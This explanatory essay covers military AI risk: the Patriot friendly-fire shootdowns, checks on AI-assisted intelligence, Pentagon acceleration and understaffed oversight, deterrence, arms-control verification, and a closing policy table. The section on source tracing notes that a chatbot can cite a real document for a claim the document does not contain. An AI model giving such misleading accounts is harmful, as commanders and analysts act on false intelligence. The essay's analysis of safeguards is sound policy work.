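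A halt button does little good if the crew misunderstands what the machine is about to do. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and then an American one, killing three airmen. In Paul Scharre's account, the crew that shot down the American jet had put its launchers on standby after the first accident. When a false missile track appeared, the commander ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired because it was still in automatic mode. The crew had the authority to prevent the shot but did not realise that readying the launchers would cause it.

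### Checking intelligence before using force

In the near miss with the Chinese ship, people prepared to act on a chatbot's mistake. Limits on weapons would not have prevented this, but three checks could make such a mistake easier to catch.

The first rule is to label what AI contributed to a report. A note that an analyst "used AI" will soon appear on nearly every report, and readers will stop noticing it. A label on each important claim would be more useful, especially if it separated translation and summary from inference. An officer can rely fairly safely on an AI summary of a cargo manifest, but would want to know if AI had inferred what the cargo was for.

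Another check is to trace each claim to its source. US intelligence agencies already expect analysts to cite sources in finished reports, but a chatbot can cite a real document for something the document doesn't contain, so someone has to open the original. A good record of sources would also let an agency withdraw a false claim from every report that repeated it. In May 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency warned that an Iraqi defector had fabricated information about mobile weapons laboratories. The claims still appeared in a national intelligence estimate that October and in Colin Powell's speech to the UN the following February.

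The strongest check is to require independent confirmation before using force. Suppose again that 1 in 100 suspicious ships carries nuclear components, and that an analysis flags 90% of those ships and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 ships, it would flag 9 with components and 99 without. If a second analysis were equally accurate and made independent errors, both would flag about 8 ships with components and 10 without. By boarding only the ships flagged by both, the navy would board 18 ships instead of 108 and miss only about one more ship carrying components.

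Because agencies that share a model also share its mistakes, the rule should require different evidence and not just a second agency's signature.

Confirmation may be impossible when an attack is minutes away, so any workable rule needs an exception for self-defence. The exception could become a loophole if an AI system also supplied the evidence that an attack was imminent. Governments could limit this risk by allowing only defensive action, such as moving ships or shooting down missiles, when the evidence is unconfirmed. The US military has no single standard for how much checking is enough, so commanders currently have to decide for themselves.

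### Acceleration and oversight at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, by contrast, treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. In a memo KJZZ quotes, the department said it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". The strategy also lets officials waive requirements that are not in law. Directive 3000.09 is an internal rule, so a defense secretary could change it without asking Congress.

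Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that the Pentagon's use of AI had risen to almost 19 times its earlier level, with adoption still below 50%.

Oversight has not kept up. The three-of-ten staffing figure for the Pentagon's responsible-AI office comes from an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Oliverio adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. A working council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

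The GAO also surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to give reliable percentages for the rest, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had at least begun to follow the principles, which come from a 2021 memo. But the GAO's Alissa Czyz told KJZZ that the memo did not have the force of a department instruction.

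An understaffed office makes it less likely that a lesson from one project will reach the others. It doesn't show that any particular weapon is unsafe, since the armed services do their own testing.

### The argument for speed

Supporters of acceleration have a serious argument that speed can help prevent war, as well as make forces more efficient. If a country's forces react slowly, a rival may think a surprise attack would succeed, which weakens deterrence. For example, if 40 missiles approach a ship within a minute and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot, the officer can approve only 12. An enemy that knew about this rule could plan to send more missiles than the officer had time to approve shots against.

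The argument is strongest for missile defence, where a person who has to approve every shot could get the crew killed. It is much weaker for decisions that already take longer. Preparing to board a ship takes hours, and planning an air campaign takes days, so an extra 20 minutes of checking would hardly affect deterrence. The delay could matter for a strike on a mobile launcher that is about to move, where a commander would have to weigh losing the target against the chance that it is the wrong one.

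Fast systems also deter only if they work. Owen Daniels, of a Georgetown University research centre, told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. Testing fits that description because it finds faults that would also lose battles. The description is less true of limits on targets, which give up some military advantage to lower the risk of escalation. A government is more likely to accept that loss if it can tell that its rival has accepted it too.

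### Why a treaty is hard to verify

Suppose China wanted to confirm that American drones could not attack a crewed ship without an order. Watching them fly would not help, because the US Navy could later change their software. Chinese inspectors would need to see the code and how the Navy updated it, which would also show them how to defeat the drones.

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argues that the difficulty of arms control depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Missile silos are easy to recognise, so satellites can monitor them. Uranium enrichment for power stations can resemble enrichment for bombs, but it happens at a small number of plants that inspectors can visit. AI is hard to monitor for both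 reasons. The same chips and models can write emails or select targets, and they are in use almost everywhere. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would expose many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of hard-to-distinguish uses and wide integration a "dead zone" for arms control.

Instead of a general treaty on military AI, governments could limit narrower things that a rival can recognise or inspect without learning too much else. They could regulate how autonomous vehicles behave, for example by requiring unmanned boats to keep a certain distance from crewed warships. Radar would show whether the boats complied, whatever software they ran. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents in 2021, modelled on the Cold War rules for encounters at sea.

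Governments could also limit the weapons that leave leaders little time to decide. In the AI Frontiers essay, Singer argues that regulating hypersonic weapons would do more for stability than rules against an AI launching a nuclear strike. A glider on a long-range missile has no civilian use and is fairly easy to count. Russia showed its Avangard glider to American inspectors in 2019 under the New START treaty, but that treaty expired in February 2026 and did not cover China or shorter-range weapons. Any new limits would need the agreement of the countries that are building hypersonic weapons.

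None of these rules addresses the fear that AI will soon make a rival much stronger. Mueller's strategies of denial, punishment and reassurance are more relevant to that danger. The table compares the main policies by whether each would block a direct, mixed or indirect pathway to war.

| Policy | Pathway it would block | Evidence that it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Direct: a machine launches nuclear weapons | Several nuclear states accept the principle, though few leaders seem tempted to break it | Leaves warning and planning open, and North Korea has not joined |
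| Separate sensors for nuclear warning | Mixed: a leader launches after a false alarm | Other sensors exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 | Takes time, and rivals can't verify it |
| Limits on area, time and target for autonomous weapons | Direct: automated forces fire on each other | RAND's 2020 wargame and the Patriot accidents show the danger, but no trial has measured the benefit | US rules exclude cyber systems and allow waivers |
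| Labels, source trails and independent confirmation | Mixed: a commander acts on false intelligence | Returning to the original intelligence reportedly stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship | Urgent cases need an exception, which could become a loophole |
| Incident channels and hotlines | Direct or mixed: a rival takes an accident for an attack | The Moscow-Washington line carried useful messages in 1967 | China has often not answered during a crisis |
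| Limits on hypersonic weapons | Indirect: leaders have too little time to decide | Inspectors examined Avangard under New START | The main builders have little wish to stop |
| Resilience and reassurance | Indirect: a state attacks before its rival gets stronger | Mostly theory and Cold War experience | Expensive, and promises about future AI are hard to trust |
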